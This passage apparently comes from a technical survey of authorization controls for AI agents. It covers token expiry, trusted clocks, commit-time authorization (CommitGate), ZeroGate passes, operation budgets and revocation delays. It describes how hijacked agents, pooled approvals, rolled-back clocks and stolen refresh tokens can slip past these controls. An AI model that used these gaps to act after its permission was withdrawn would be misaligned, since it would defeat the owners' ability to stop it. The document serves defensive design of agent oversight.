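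Macaroons therefore enforce the delegation rule without the issuer's help. The coordinator can still pass on its macaroon unchanged, which gives the researcher access until 15:00. Because agents can delegate without telling the issuer, the issuer may not know who holds copies. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, the OpenID Foundation considers revocation across such offline chains "largely unsolved". This strengthens the case for time caveats, since every copy includes the time limit.

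A caveat can also require recent proof from another service, such as proof that an approval still stands. If that proof expires after a minute, the agent has to keep requesting more, which brings back some of the dependence on a central service that macaroons were designed to avoid.

### Whose clock decides

The service that enforces an expiry time must use its own clock. An agent's clock may be wrong, and an attacker who has taken over the agent can report a false time. Language models are a particularly unreliable source because they get the current time from a prompt or a tool, and an attacker may be able to alter either. The agent can use its own estimate of the time to decide when to renew a token, but the service should ignore that estimate when deciding whether to accept one.

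The service's clock can be wrong too. A clock that runs 30 minutes slow is a security problem because the service accepts the release token until 02:40 instead of 02:10, plus the usual allowance. If the clock runs 30 minutes fast, the service starts refusing the token before the release begins, which stops legitimate work.

An attacker who can set a service's clock back by a day can revive tokens that expired during that day, provided the service still trusts the keys that signed them. Replay protection may also fail, because the service deletes a token's identifier once the token expires and so has no record that the token was used. To prevent this, a service can store the latest time its clock has reached and stop accepting tokens if the clock jumps back by more than a small amount.

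Most computers set their clocks over the network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Basic NTP replies carry no cryptographic proof of their source, so an attacker on the network path can forge them. Franke, Sibold and colleagues addressed this in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (2020), an IETF standard. The computer and the time server first establish shared keys over an encrypted connection. Each reply then carries an authentication code and matches a particular request, so an attacker cannot forge a reply or reuse an old one.

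The attacker can still delay a genuine reply. NTP assumes that messages take equally long in each direction, and if they don't, its estimate can be wrong by up to half the round-trip time. A four-second delay can therefore shift the clock by about two seconds. A computer can keep the error much smaller than the usual 60-second allowance by ignoring replies that take too long.

Authenticated time does not help if the time server is wrong, so a service should compare several servers. Startup is also difficult because the encrypted connection to a time server relies on certificates that expire, and a machine that does not yet have the correct time cannot check whether they are still valid.

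### Authority left over after the task

Even with perfect clocks, an expiry time is a guess about how long the work will take. Suppose an agent receives a ten-minute token at 02:00 to update an online shop, and the shop's servers switch to the new version at 02:03. The agent can still use the deployment service for seven minutes after it no longer needs access. With a one-hour token, it could do so for 57 minutes. An attacker who hijacks the agent in that time needs no new permission to use the service.

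A shorter expiry time reduces how long a token stays valid after its task is finished. If a release usually takes three minutes, a five-minute token leaves about two spare minutes. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Shortening the expiry time works well when the length of a task is predictable. If the release occasionally takes 20 minutes, a 20-minute token leaves 17 spare minutes on most nights. A five-minute token with renewal leaves much less, as long as the issuer refuses to renew it once the release is finished. The issuer therefore needs to know when the release is finished, and an expiry time alone does not provide that information.

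Shortening token lifetimes has other limits. A fast agent can do a lot before even a short-lived token expires, and a slow one may lose access mid-task. AARC advises against lifetimes under 15 minutes for tokens that services verify offline, but the shop's release takes only three minutes.

Shorter token lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the issuer, which removes some of expiry's appeal. With one-hour tokens renewed at staggered times, a ten-minute failure at the issuer interrupts about one agent in six. If the tokens last only five minutes, every agent's token expires before the issuer recovers. Shortening a token's lifetime therefore reduces both how long a withdrawn permission can remain usable and how long agents can keep working without the issuer.

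## The case for checking again at the moment of effect

A permission with an expiry time stays valid until that time, even if its owner withdraws it earlier. When the online shop's engineer withdrew approval at 01:50, the agent's token stayed valid until 02:10 and the release went ahead. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization to close that gap. Under this scheme, the service that makes a change must confirm, at the last point where it can still withhold the change, that someone's current authority covers exactly that change. An earlier check can prevent wasted work, but it never counts as permission.

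*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) traces the principle of checking again at the moment of effect to complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 rule that a system should check authority at every protected access. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in language-model agents, using 66 realistic tasks. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring of outside data and fused tools reduced the vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8%.

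Even a check made milliseconds before an action can be out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend ten credits a day and has already spent nine. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Each request passes because it would bring the total to ten, but if both transfers go through, the team has spent eleven. A database that detects conflicts only when two programs change the same record would miss this, because the transfers change different account records.

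Peng and Wu require the outcome to match some order in which the system checks each transfer against the budget immediately before making it. Whichever transfer comes second then fails, because the team has already spent its ten credits. Likewise, if one transfer goes through while the other waits for a manager, the manager's approval no longer fits the budget. The system has to check again, unless it set the credit aside when the wait began.

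### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro's rule requires more than a live approval. It divides the evidence for a change into five kinds, and the table shows how they apply to the shop's release.

| Evidence | What must hold when the change takes effect | In the shop's release |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (*g*) | A live permission names this exact effect | The engineer's approval still stands |
| Premise (*P*) | The outside facts behind the permission are still true | The servers still run the version that the release is meant to replace |
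| Dependency (*O*) | Earlier steps have finished | The tests are complete |
| Binding (*b*) | The request matches what the permission covers | The package, target and operation are the approved ones |
| Eligibility (*e*) | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the workflow that sent the command |

Different systems are usually responsible for these facts. An approval service records the grant, the deployment service tracks what the servers are running, and the program that coordinates the workflow records whether someone has cancelled it. Each system signs a claim about its own fact. The agent can pass along the identifiers of these claims, but it cannot issue or alter the claims.

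A set of claims offered in support of one effect is a justification, *J*. Let *c* be the exact effect, described by its identifier, target, operation and a fingerprint of its contents, and let *x* combine *c* with the owners' current records. The justification is valid when

Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

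The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure makes the justification invalid. The first three conditions apply to the justification as a whole. It must contain every kind of evidence the policy requires exactly once (Shape), each claim must come from an issuer trusted for that kind of claim (Trusted), and every claim must name this same justification (Coherent). The last five conditions are the rows of the table. All policies require a grant and a binding, but a policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they do not apply.

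An agent may hold several justifications for one effect, for example because two managers approved it separately. If 𝒞 is the set of them, the service may apply the effect when

CTA(*x*, 𝒞) = there is a *J* in 𝒞 such that Valid(*x*, *J*)

One manager can therefore withdraw without blocking a change that the other still approves. Standing permissions, such as OpenClaw's "Allow Always", can also meet the rule, but only if the issuer records their full scope and derives a fresh claim from it for each exact effect.

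### An approval that nobody gave

Without the Coherent condition, the service can accept a change that no live approval covers. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent tries to change the status of a support ticket. The ticket's owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but never withdraws approval 3.

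The agent then submits the change. A service that checks each fact separately looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It also looks for a claim with the current version of the ticket and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, so the service applies the change.

| Claims presented | Grant | Ticket version claimed | Facts checked separately | One complete justification required |
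|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3's own | Live | 7, out of date | Refused | Refused |
| Approval 4's own | Revoked | 8, current | Refused | Refused |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Live | 8, current | **Accepted** | Refused |

Suppose the edit that produced version 8 recorded a complaint from the customer. The owner approved the change before the complaint, approved it again afterwards, and then changed their mind. The mixed claims make it look as though the owner currently approves version 8, when they do not. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. It can happen without forgery, because a program can assemble the mixture by collecting whichever claim is current for each kind of evidence.

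Checking facts separately requires a current claim for each kind of evidence, while commit-time authorization requires a single justification whose claims are current for every kind. The grant from approval 3 and the version from approval 4 name different justifications, so the Coherent condition fails. An agent with valid authority can still act under this condition. If the owner had left approval 4 in force, the service would still reject the mixture, but it would accept approval 4's own complete set of claims. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) similarly requires one live lease, a temporary grant of authority, to cover everything, so an agent cannot combine several. Santos-Grueiro extends the rule to claims that come from different owners.

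The protection depends on how the issuers label their claims. If an issuer reuses an identifier, or a program wrongly attaches version 8 to approval 3 when it assembles the claims, the mixture becomes coherent and passes the check. A simpler design avoids some of these errors by writing the ticket's version into the approval itself. How much pooling matters in practice is also unknown. None of the 17 advisories about agent products involves it, and Santos-Grueiro demonstrates it only in constructed cases. In one case, the software applied the mixed approval when the coherence check was removed and refused it when the check was restored.

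### CommitGate's two checks

CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's program for applying the rule. It sits in front of the service and receives an effect, a policy and an ordered list of justifications.

1. If the list is empty, CommitGate notes that evidence is missing.
2. It takes the next justification and checks that every required kind of evidence is present. If one is absent, it notes this and moves on.
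3. It looks up the current state of each fact in the owners' records.
4. It tests the full validity condition. If any part fails, it moves on to the next justification.
5. At the first valid justification, it sends the effect to the service. The service tests the authority again and applies the change in one atomic operation.
6. If no justification passes, CommitGate refuses. It reports missing evidence if it noted any, and otherwise reports that the evidence was complete but out of date, mismatched or no longer eligible.

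The first four steps are provisional, because the engineer can still withdraw the approval in the few milliseconds between CommitGate's response and the release.

The service closes this gap by locking its records while it reads the approval and makes the change, so no withdrawal can take effect between the two steps. If a withdrawal arrives before the lock is taken, the service refuses the change. A later withdrawal must wait until the lock is released, which is too late to stop the change. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a withdrawal attempted between the check and the write waited until the write had finished. With the lock removed, the withdrawal took effect first, but the write still went ahead.

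Services can get the same result in other ways. A Git repository, which stores successive versions of software, can refuse to update its published version unless both the approval record and the old version match what the request expects. Santos-Grueiro's three purpose-built services go further and repeat the whole selection of a justification while holding their lock. If two managers have approved a change and one withdraws at the last moment, a service that rechecks only the justification CommitGate chose may refuse the change, while one that repeats the selection finds the other manager's approval.

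A service that performs every check itself does not need CommitGate for safety, although CommitGate still offers an early refusal, a choice among justifications and an explanation of what was missing. The Git repository does need CommitGate for safety, because the repository checks only the facts that can change and relies on CommitGate to check the rest.

### When approvals and resources have different owners

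The lock works because one service holds both the approval and the thing that changes. If a separate approval service records the engineer's decision, the deployment service cannot lock that record. It can check whether the approval still stands, but the response may be out of date by the time it arrives.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the justification that CommitGate selected and issues a reservation for that exact effect. It specifies the original grant, the policy version, the effect, the resource version, a lifetime *τ* and a nonce. The deployment service checks the reservation, records the nonce as used and makes the change in one atomic operation. An attempt fails if the reservation has already been used or the resource version has changed.

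The lifetime runs on two clocks. If each clock is within *ε* of the true time, then

time of use ≤ time of issue + *τ* + 2*ε*

One *ε* accounts for the approval service's clock, which may be fast and so set the end time too late. The other accounts for the deployment service's clock, which may be slow and so reach that end time late. If a reservation issued at 02:03:00 has a lifetime of 10 seconds and each clock may be wrong by 50 milliseconds, the deployment service could accept it until 02:03:10.1.

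If the engineer withdraws the approval one second after the service issues the reservation, the release can still go ahead at any point in the next 9.1 seconds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a simulated clock. The approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that lasted until tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12. The service refused it at tick 13.

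Commit-time authorization between separate services therefore still relies on an expiry time. The reservation is much narrower than an ordinary token because it covers one exact effect, once, for seconds instead of an hour. But it does not fully meet the requirement that only current authority counts. The approval service also checks dependencies and eligibility only when it issues the reservation, so cancelling the workflow a second later does not stop the change either. Stopping it immediately would require reservations that the approval service can revoke, or a commit that both services carry out together.

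In *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), the service also receives a short-lived permit for one exact action, but it checks for revocation again immediately before the effect. It refuses any permit issued before the owner withdrew the grant. The design assumes that the service has current revocation records, but separate ownership makes this difficult. When Santos-Grueiro ran Zheng and Yang's unmodified code, it refused revoked grants but still applied a permit for version 7 of a ticket to version 8. A reservation tied to version 7 would have failed instead of acting on version 8.

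Checking authority at the moment of effect is harder when an outside provider carries out the action. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a reimbursement email after a user approves it. If the provider can combine the authorization check and the change in one transaction, a revocation can stop the change at any point before it happens. Other providers accept a request and act on it later. For these, AID-Guard makes its last authority check when it records the request as submitted, and a later revocation does not cancel the request. The email may still go out, so the system has to find out what happened before it tries again. A payment company or mail service that does not check the customer's approval records cannot apply commit-time authorization, even if the customer checks carefully on its own side.

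### ZeroGate's early approval

Repeating a full review at the last moment is wasteful when nothing has changed since an earlier one. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) proposes doing the full review in advance and running fewer checks at the moment of release. This suits actions the agent knows completely beforehand, such as the scheduled upload of a finished report.

In Wang's worked example, an agent's software uploads a 128-byte file to cloud storage. It first describes the exact action, including the destination, the file's length and a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). An issuer reviews the description and signs a pass for that one upload. The pass includes a fingerprint of the whole description, an expiry time, a nonce, and references to the policy and the system's state at the time of approval.

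Just before the upload, trusted software rebuilds the description and its fingerprint from the file it is about to send, instead of copying the fingerprint from the pass. The gate checks the issuer's signature and compares the fingerprints. It also checks the expiry time and the recorded policy and state, marks the nonce as used and stores a receipt, all in one database transaction. It lets the upload begin only after these steps succeed. If someone has changed even one character of the file, the fingerprints differ and the agent needs a new pass.

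The gate reads the clock after it obtains the database lock. Wang's first version read the clock before obtaining the lock, so the gate could accept a pass that had expired while it waited for another program to finish writing. Wang found the fault with a test that held the lock until a pass had expired, then corrected the code and repeated the experiments.

Wang states that the earlier review can replace a new one when six conditions hold. Under those conditions, a complete review at that moment would also have allowed any action the gate admits.

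| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The issuer reviews the action correctly and signs what it reviewed | The pass authorizes something the policy forbids |
| The pass covers every fact that could change the decision | A deployment freeze begins, but the pass says nothing about freezes |
| The software describes the real request and sends exactly that request | It fingerprints one file and uploads another |
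| The facts behind the approval are current at release | Someone revokes access elsewhere while the gate keeps an old record |
| The checks left for release are sound, including the clock | The gate accepts an expired pass |
| One lasting, atomic transaction uses up the nonce and stores the receipt | Two regional databases each accept a copy of the same pass |

The gate is guaranteed not to allow an action that a new review would refuse, but it may refuse one that a new review would allow, for instance because the pass has expired.

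ZeroGate's gate compares the pass with policy and state records in its own database, but nothing in the prototype updates those records when a decision changes elsewhere. Suppose the shop's engineer obtained a pass at 18:00 that was valid until 03:00, then withdrew the approval at 21:00. At 02:00 the package would be the same, the pass would be in date and the nonce would be unused, so the gate would allow the release unless someone had recorded the withdrawal in its database. The fingerprint, expiry time and nonce limit an early approval to one package, one period and one use, but they cannot show that the approval still stands.

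Wang tested gates on 1,360 inputs that they should refuse. A gate with the complete set of checks accepted none, one without the checks for current policy, state and revocation accepted 240, and one that compared only the exact action accepted 1,200. Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so these numbers depend on the choice of cases and do not predict failures in use.

In Wang's tests, each pass worked only once. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, the gate admitted one. In another test, Wang stopped the program after the gate had admitted an upload but before the upload began. No file existed, but the pass was used up, and the gate rejected a second attempt to use it. The test software recovered by resending the saved request.

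That crash also shows how ZeroGate differs from commit-time authorization. ZeroGate's transaction ends when it gives permission, and the upload follows as a separate step, so authority can change in between. If a policy requires authority at the moment of effect, the receiving service has to make its own check or the system needs some other guarantee.

### Services under test

Santos-Grueiro tested the main argument with a ticket service and a separate service that managed its approvals. Five language models each prepared a change to a ticket. The test software then withdrew the approval, either before or just after the last preliminary check, without changing the ticket.

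| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket service checks the ticket's version | Change applied | Change applied |
| Agent's software checks both services first | Refused | Change applied |
| A staged check of both services, not atomic with the change | Refused | Change applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

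Every method still applied the change when the approval was still in place or when a new alternative approval had replaced it. The study comprised 300 runs, but all 15 runs in each combination of case and protection ended the same way, so it gives 20 results, each repeated 15 times. Each withdrawal also came before the approval service issued a reservation, so the delay that a live reservation can cause appears only in the simulated-clock test.

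A second experiment compared four setups on 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized cases, using three services that each held all the relevant records. With no protection, the services applied all 12 unauthorized changes. A final check of the resource alone still let nine through. A service that made the full check atomically, under its own lock, stopped all 12, and so did CommitGate in front of the same service. The gain in safety came from the atomic check, as the design implies, while CommitGate identified which evidence was missing.

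The most practical test used LangChain's unmodified approval component. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the software pauses when an agent requests a sensitive tool call, saves the state, waits for a person's decision, and then resumes and runs the approved call. The wait can be long, and the component does not recheck the facts when it resumes.

Santos-Grueiro ran five cases with each of the five models, and in every case the owner changed something the agent could have read. Of the 25 runs, 23 reached the point where the change occurred. LangChain alone let all 28 of the agents' pending writes through without authority. In the matching protected runs, a 187-line adapter blocked all 28. The models had no turn between the owner's change and the execution, so a more careful model could not have prevented the writes. Santos-Grueiro chose cases in which authority would disappear,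 so the result does not estimate how often LangChain applies unauthorized writes in ordinary use.

In a larger set of tasks, the models attempted 131 writes through the protected path. The service applied all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Santos-Grueiro judged the LangChain results from the owners' logs, using rules written without CommitGate. Those results are therefore stronger evidence than those from some of the other studies, in which the service and the scorer applied the same rule, so a score of zero unauthorized changes was certain in advance.

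One failure required no outside change. The models sometimes sent two writes together, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain without the protection applied the second write in all five runs, while the protected version refused it in all five.

Whether that refusal is desirable depends on the policy. A reviewer who approved both writes together may well have wanted both. The policy in these tests tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read also caused 16 refusals across the five models. In another experiment, counters that covered a whole service caused nine harmless changes to be refused. All nine went through when the claims covered only the facts relevant to each effect. A check at the moment of effect can therefore be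 too strict as well as too loose, depending on which facts the policy ties to the approval.

Shu tested a related mechanism on 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing attacks on agents. A separate program changed the circumstances after approval, leaving 5,899 calls valid and 4,403 invalid. Checking only at approval let every invalid call through. At commit, checking only that the action was the same let through 61% of the invalid calls, and checking only the state and authority let through 39%. The full check blocked every invalid call and allowed every valid one.

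Shu's mechanism did worse against problems it had no rule for. On 2,560 simulated attacks from Zheng and Yang's test suite, it let through 25%. Zheng and Yang's system let through none, but they had built the suite around the faults their system was meant to catch. Shu also tested a reimplementation based on Santos-Grueiro's work, which the paper calls "CommitGuard-faithful", and it let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and a different service, and that the suite also tests other properties, such as where data came from. The reply is reasonable, but the results still count against any claim that checking at the right moment is enough, because a service can only check the facts that its policy lists.

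### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro modeled commit-time authorization mathematically and proved its main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In the model, owners can revoke grants, change resources or cancel workflows at any time between two commits. By the central theorem, every effect in the resulting log had at least one complete, valid justification at the moment the service applied it. By another theorem, the service can use a reservation only once, only for its exact effect and only within *τ* + 2*ε* of its issue.

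A stronger result covers the ticket example. If the policy requires a premise, every accepted change has a live approval that its owner gave at the resource's current version. This proof assumes honest issuers, who give every justification a unique identifier and record the version that was current when the owner gave the approval. It also assumes that a resource never returns to an earlier version number.

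The central theorem rests on conditions that an organisation has to meet for itself:

- Every protected effect must pass through the service that makes the check. An agent with a second set of credentials, or a script that writes directly to the database, falls outside the proof.
- The service must check and apply each change in one atomic step.
- The policy must list every fact that matters if a valid justification is to mean that the change is really authorized. If it leaves out a deployment freeze, the service can release software during the freeze and still satisfy the theorem.

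Santos-Grueiro also used Lean to check 20 counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. They include a write that bypasses the service and a commit that relies on a selection made before a revocation. In a separate test, CommitGate's lookup falsely reported that evidence was current, and all three preliminary checks passed.

The proofs apply to the model, not to the Python programs in the experiments, and they do not cover crashes, policy changes or loss of the record of used nonces. The two prototypes that link separate services also do not meet the honest-issuer condition. One takes the ticket's version from what the agent observed, and the tests were set up so that this matched the version the owner had approved. An organisation that copied this prototype would need to take the version from the approval record instead. Otherwise, an agent that read the ticket after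 an edit could attach the new version to an old approval, and the service would accept it.

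## The case for counting operations instead of seconds

A service that checks authority at every effect must get a current answer each time from whoever owns the approval. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* proposes letting an agent act on an earlier answer for a fixed number of operations before it must ask again. An operation here is one call to a service, such as reading or updating a customer record.

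Parakhin objects to expiry times because agents act so quickly that a delay that hardly matters with a person can matter a great deal with an agent. Suppose a company withdraws a permission, but the token for it stays valid for another 60 seconds. A person who makes one request a second can make 60 more before the token expires. An agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000, and at the 10,000 a second that large cloud systems reach, the total is 600,000.

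### Four limits on unauthorized operations

An operation is unauthorized if the agent performs it after the issuer withdraws permission. Let *v* be the agent's speed in operations per second.

With pushed revocation, the issuer sends a notice as soon as someone withdraws the permission. If the notice takes *d* seconds to arrive, an agent that performs *v* operations per second can perform *v* × *d* operations in the meantime.

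With periodic checking, the agent or the service asks the issuer every *c* seconds whether the permission is still valid. In the worst case, the permission is withdrawn just after a check, and the agent keeps working for *c* seconds until the next check and up to *d* more seconds until the answer arrives.

With expiry alone, the worst case is a withdrawal just after the issuer creates the token, which leaves the agent its whole lifetime, *T*.

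An operation budget limits an agent's permission by number of operations instead of by time. The issuer grants *n* operations, and each one the agent performs reduces the number left. If the agent has performed *k* operations when the issuer withdraws the permission, it can perform only *n* − *k* more, however fast it works. It then needs a new budget, which the issuer refuses.

| Method | Most unauthorized operations | With *v* = 100, *d* = 5, *c* = 23, *T* = 60, *n* = 50 |
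|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | *v* × *d* | 500 |
| Periodic checking | *v* × (*c* + *d*) | 2,800 |
| Expiry | *v* × *T* | 6,000 |
| Operation budget | *n* | 50 |

### A token as a cached copy

Parakhin takes the idea of a budget from computer hardware. A modern processor has several cores, and each keeps copies of the data it uses most in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become out of date. Some processors then invalidate every other copy. Some graphics processors instead let copies expire after a set time, or fetch fresh values only at certain synchronization points in a program.

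A token is like a cached copy of an access decision. After revocation changes the original decision, an agent that still holds the token is working from an outdated copy. Pushed revocation invalidates the copies, and expiry puts a time limit on them. An operation budget creates synchronization points, because the agent gets the current decision each time it renews.

The comparison is loose in one respect. Programmers put synchronization points where a program needs fresh data, such as just before it reads a result from another core, but a budget runs out at the fiftieth operation, which may come long after the most important one. Parakhin claims a structural equivalence rather than an exact match, and supports it by listing the corresponding state changes. The limit of *n* follows from counting operations, so it doesn't depend on the analogy.

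### Three simulated scenarios

Parakhin compared the four methods in a simulator that advances in steps called ticks. In each tick, agents attempt operations, the issuer processes revocations and the network delivers any messages that are due. The simulator contains no language model and no real service. Each method ran ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 120 runs. The table gives the average number of unauthorized operations.

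| Scenario | Pushed revocation | Periodic checking | Expiry | Operation budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, 100 operations a tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Banking, each agent active in about half the ticks | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Sudden burst of 12 operations a tick | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

In the first scenario, one agent synchronizes sales records, and the issuer revokes its permission at the start. The scenario uses the settings in the earlier table, with ticks in place of seconds. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in the scenario is random, and 6,000 is just 100 × 60. The results confirm that the program follows the formulas, but they are not evidence about deployed agents.

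The count for periodic checking does not match the stated settings. Parakhin predicts 2,400 using a network delay of one tick, but the scenario sets it at five, which gives a limit of 2,800. The simulator seems to answer checks faster than it delivers revocation notices, which favours periodic checking.

In the banking scenario, an attacker compromises a payment agent at tick 100, and the issuer has to revoke permissions along a three-level chain of delegation. Tokens last 120 ticks, and the budget is 60 operations. The operation budget did slightly worse than time-based expiry, and its results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.0 compared with 2.6.

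The agents' speed explains most of this. An agent that acts in half the ticks makes about 60 operations in 120 ticks, so the budget and the token lifetime set roughly the same limit. At the revocation, the tokens had only 20 ticks left, and an agent that had worked since the start would have had only about ten operations left. Three such agents would make about 30 unauthorized operations under either method, which is close to both results. If the revocation had come just after the issuer created the tokens and budgets, both results could have been several times higher.

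In the third scenario, an agent suddenly starts performing 12 operations a tick, and a monitoring program detects the change and revokes its permissions. Parakhin reports that the budget, here 100 operations, allowed 184 times fewer unauthorized operations than expiry. But that ratio depends on when the simulation stopped. The tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended at tick 300, so no token expired. At the same rate, the count for expiry would have passed 35,000 before the tokens expired.

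Periodic checking did best in this scenario because agents learned of the revocation after 1.9 ticks on average, while pushed notices took ten. But pushed revocation does better under the formulas, with a worst case of 120 operations compared with 240 for periodic checking. Parakhin reasonably concludes that no ranking of the four methods holds in every scenario.

### How far the argument reaches

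The simulation does not support the conclusion for which Tallam cites this work, that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong for autonomous agents". At 100 operations a second, a token that lasts half a second sets the same limit as a budget of 50 operations. The advantage of a budget is that the issuer doesn't need to know how fast the agent can work. Parakhin's proposed architecture still uses expiring permissions for bulk updates of customer records, the kind of job in which expiry let through 6,000 operations.

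The simulation also left out checking before every operation, the most obvious alternative. Parakhin calls periodic checking "check-on-use", but in the fast scenario the checks came every 23 ticks, or once in 2,300 operations. Checking every operation amounts to a budget of *n* = 1. At most one unauthorized operation could then follow a revocation, and none could if the service made the check and the change in one atomic step. A larger budget needs fewer checks but allows more unauthorized operations.

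For the online shop, even a small budget may be too large, because one leftover operation is enough to release the new version after the engineer withdraws approval. Parakhin acknowledges that a budget limits the number of operations rather than the harm they do, and that an attacker could choose the *n* most damaging ones. Budgets are better suited to tasks such as copying customer records one at a time, where each operation does little harm but many together are dangerous.

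### Who keeps the count

In the simulator, each agent tracks its own remaining operations and asks for more when none remain. A hijacked agent could ignore its count, so in practice a service or gateway has to keep it. An ordinary signed token cannot store a decreasing count because its contents are fixed. The service or gateway must therefore record how many operations it has accepted under each token and update that record atomically, as it would a record of used nonces.

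An operation limit is harder to enforce when an agent uses several services. If a token allows 50 operations and eight services each keep their own count, the agent can perform 400. A shared counter restores the limit of 50, but every operation has to wait for a reply from the counter. With the same number of messages, the company could instead check before each operation whether the token has been revoked, which would stop the agent at its first operation after revocation.

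The issuer could instead divide the budget, giving the agent six operations at each of the eight services. Each service could then count operations independently. But an agent that needed 20 operations from one service would have to renew three times, even if it never used the other seven.

Delegation multiplies the budget when each agent gets its own. Three agents with separate budgets of 60 operations can perform 180 unauthorized operations between them. To keep the total at 60, an agent that delegates work has to deduct the operations it passes on from its own budget.

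### Why a budget also needs an expiry time

A slow agent can take weeks to use its budget. An agent that files two reports a day on a budget of 50 operations doesn't need to renew for 25 days, so if its owner withdraws the permission on the first day, it can keep filing reports for more than three weeks. An agent that stops working keeps its budget indefinitely, and a thief who copies its token months later can use all the remaining operations within a second.

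Adding an expiry time solves this. The most unauthorized operations the agent can make is then the smaller of the two limits:

min(*n*, *v* × *T*)

The table applies this to a budget of 50 and a lifetime of one hour.

| Agent's speed | Budget alone | Expiry alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations a day, 12 hours apart | 50, over 25 days | 1 | 1 |
| One a minute | 50, over 50 minutes | 60 | 50 |
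| 100 a second | 50, in half a second | 360,000 | 50 |

The two limits are equal when the agent's speed is *n* ÷ *T*, which here is one operation every 72 seconds. Only faster agents use up the budget before the credential expires. Parakhin advises against time-limited credentials for any agent that makes more than about ten operations a second, but the speed at which the budget becomes the tighter limit depends on the chosen budget and lifetime. None of the three scenarios tests the ten-operation threshold.

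Choosing *n* requires some idea of how many calls a task takes. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports 3,436 tool calls in 204 attempts at file and database tasks, or about 17 per attempt. A budget of 50 calls would last for nearly three attempts. Only 921 of the calls made a change, or about five per attempt, so a budget that counted only changes could be much smaller.

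### How services learn of a revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to cancel an OAuth token. The program that holds the token sends it to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that program and cancels it. This works well when a user uninstalls an agent, but a security team can't use it to cancel a token the team doesn't hold. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a security tool or an outside identity provider ask the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. Even then, according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), an agent may already have used a revoked token to get another token or start a job that no longer depends on the original.

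A service that otherwise checks only a token's signature must ask the issuer about revocations or receive notices from it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized how a service sends a token to its issuer to ask whether it is active. The service may store the reply and reuse it, which turns introspection into periodic checking. If the service keeps replies for 30 seconds, an agent that makes 100 operations a second can make 3,000 on an outdated reply. The standard also allows highly sensitive systems to store nothing and ask on every operation, which increases traffic. The simulation left out this option.

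The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notification messages about events such as a revoked session. Liu and colleagues describe a related specification, the Shared Signals Framework, which lets the issuer push each message to a receiver or hold it until the receiver requests it.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system based on this profile. Services such as Exchange, which handles email, subscribe to notices from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. A revocation then works as follows:

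1. An administrator revokes a user's sessions, and Entra sends a notice to Exchange.
2. The user's email program presents a token that has not yet expired.
3. Exchange finds the notice, rejects the token and tells the program to get a new one.
4. Entra reviews the user's access again and asks the user to log in.

Microsoft first tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made services less reliable without removing the risk. With notices in place, Microsoft allows tokens to last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour.

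Such long lifetimes are safe only if the notices cover every important event and arrive quickly. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post from the security company ERNW, found gaps in coverage. Of 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens the testers could read, only 33 supported the notices, and seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens. Programs can also request ordinary tokens from a resource that supports notices. An attacker with a stolen refresh token that isn't tied to a device can do the same, and the notices don't affect the resulting access token.

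### Measured delays

Insinuator also timed how long revoked tokens kept working, measuring three times for each combination of service and event. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes a similar test on the keys programs use to call Google's services, including its Gemini AI models. Leon deleted ten keys and sent three to five requests a second with each until it stopped working. The table shows what these delays would mean for an agent that makes 100 operations a second, if the service accepted every one until the delay ended.

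| What the owner revoked | Delay | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon access key, in earlier work that Leon cites | About 4 seconds | 400 |
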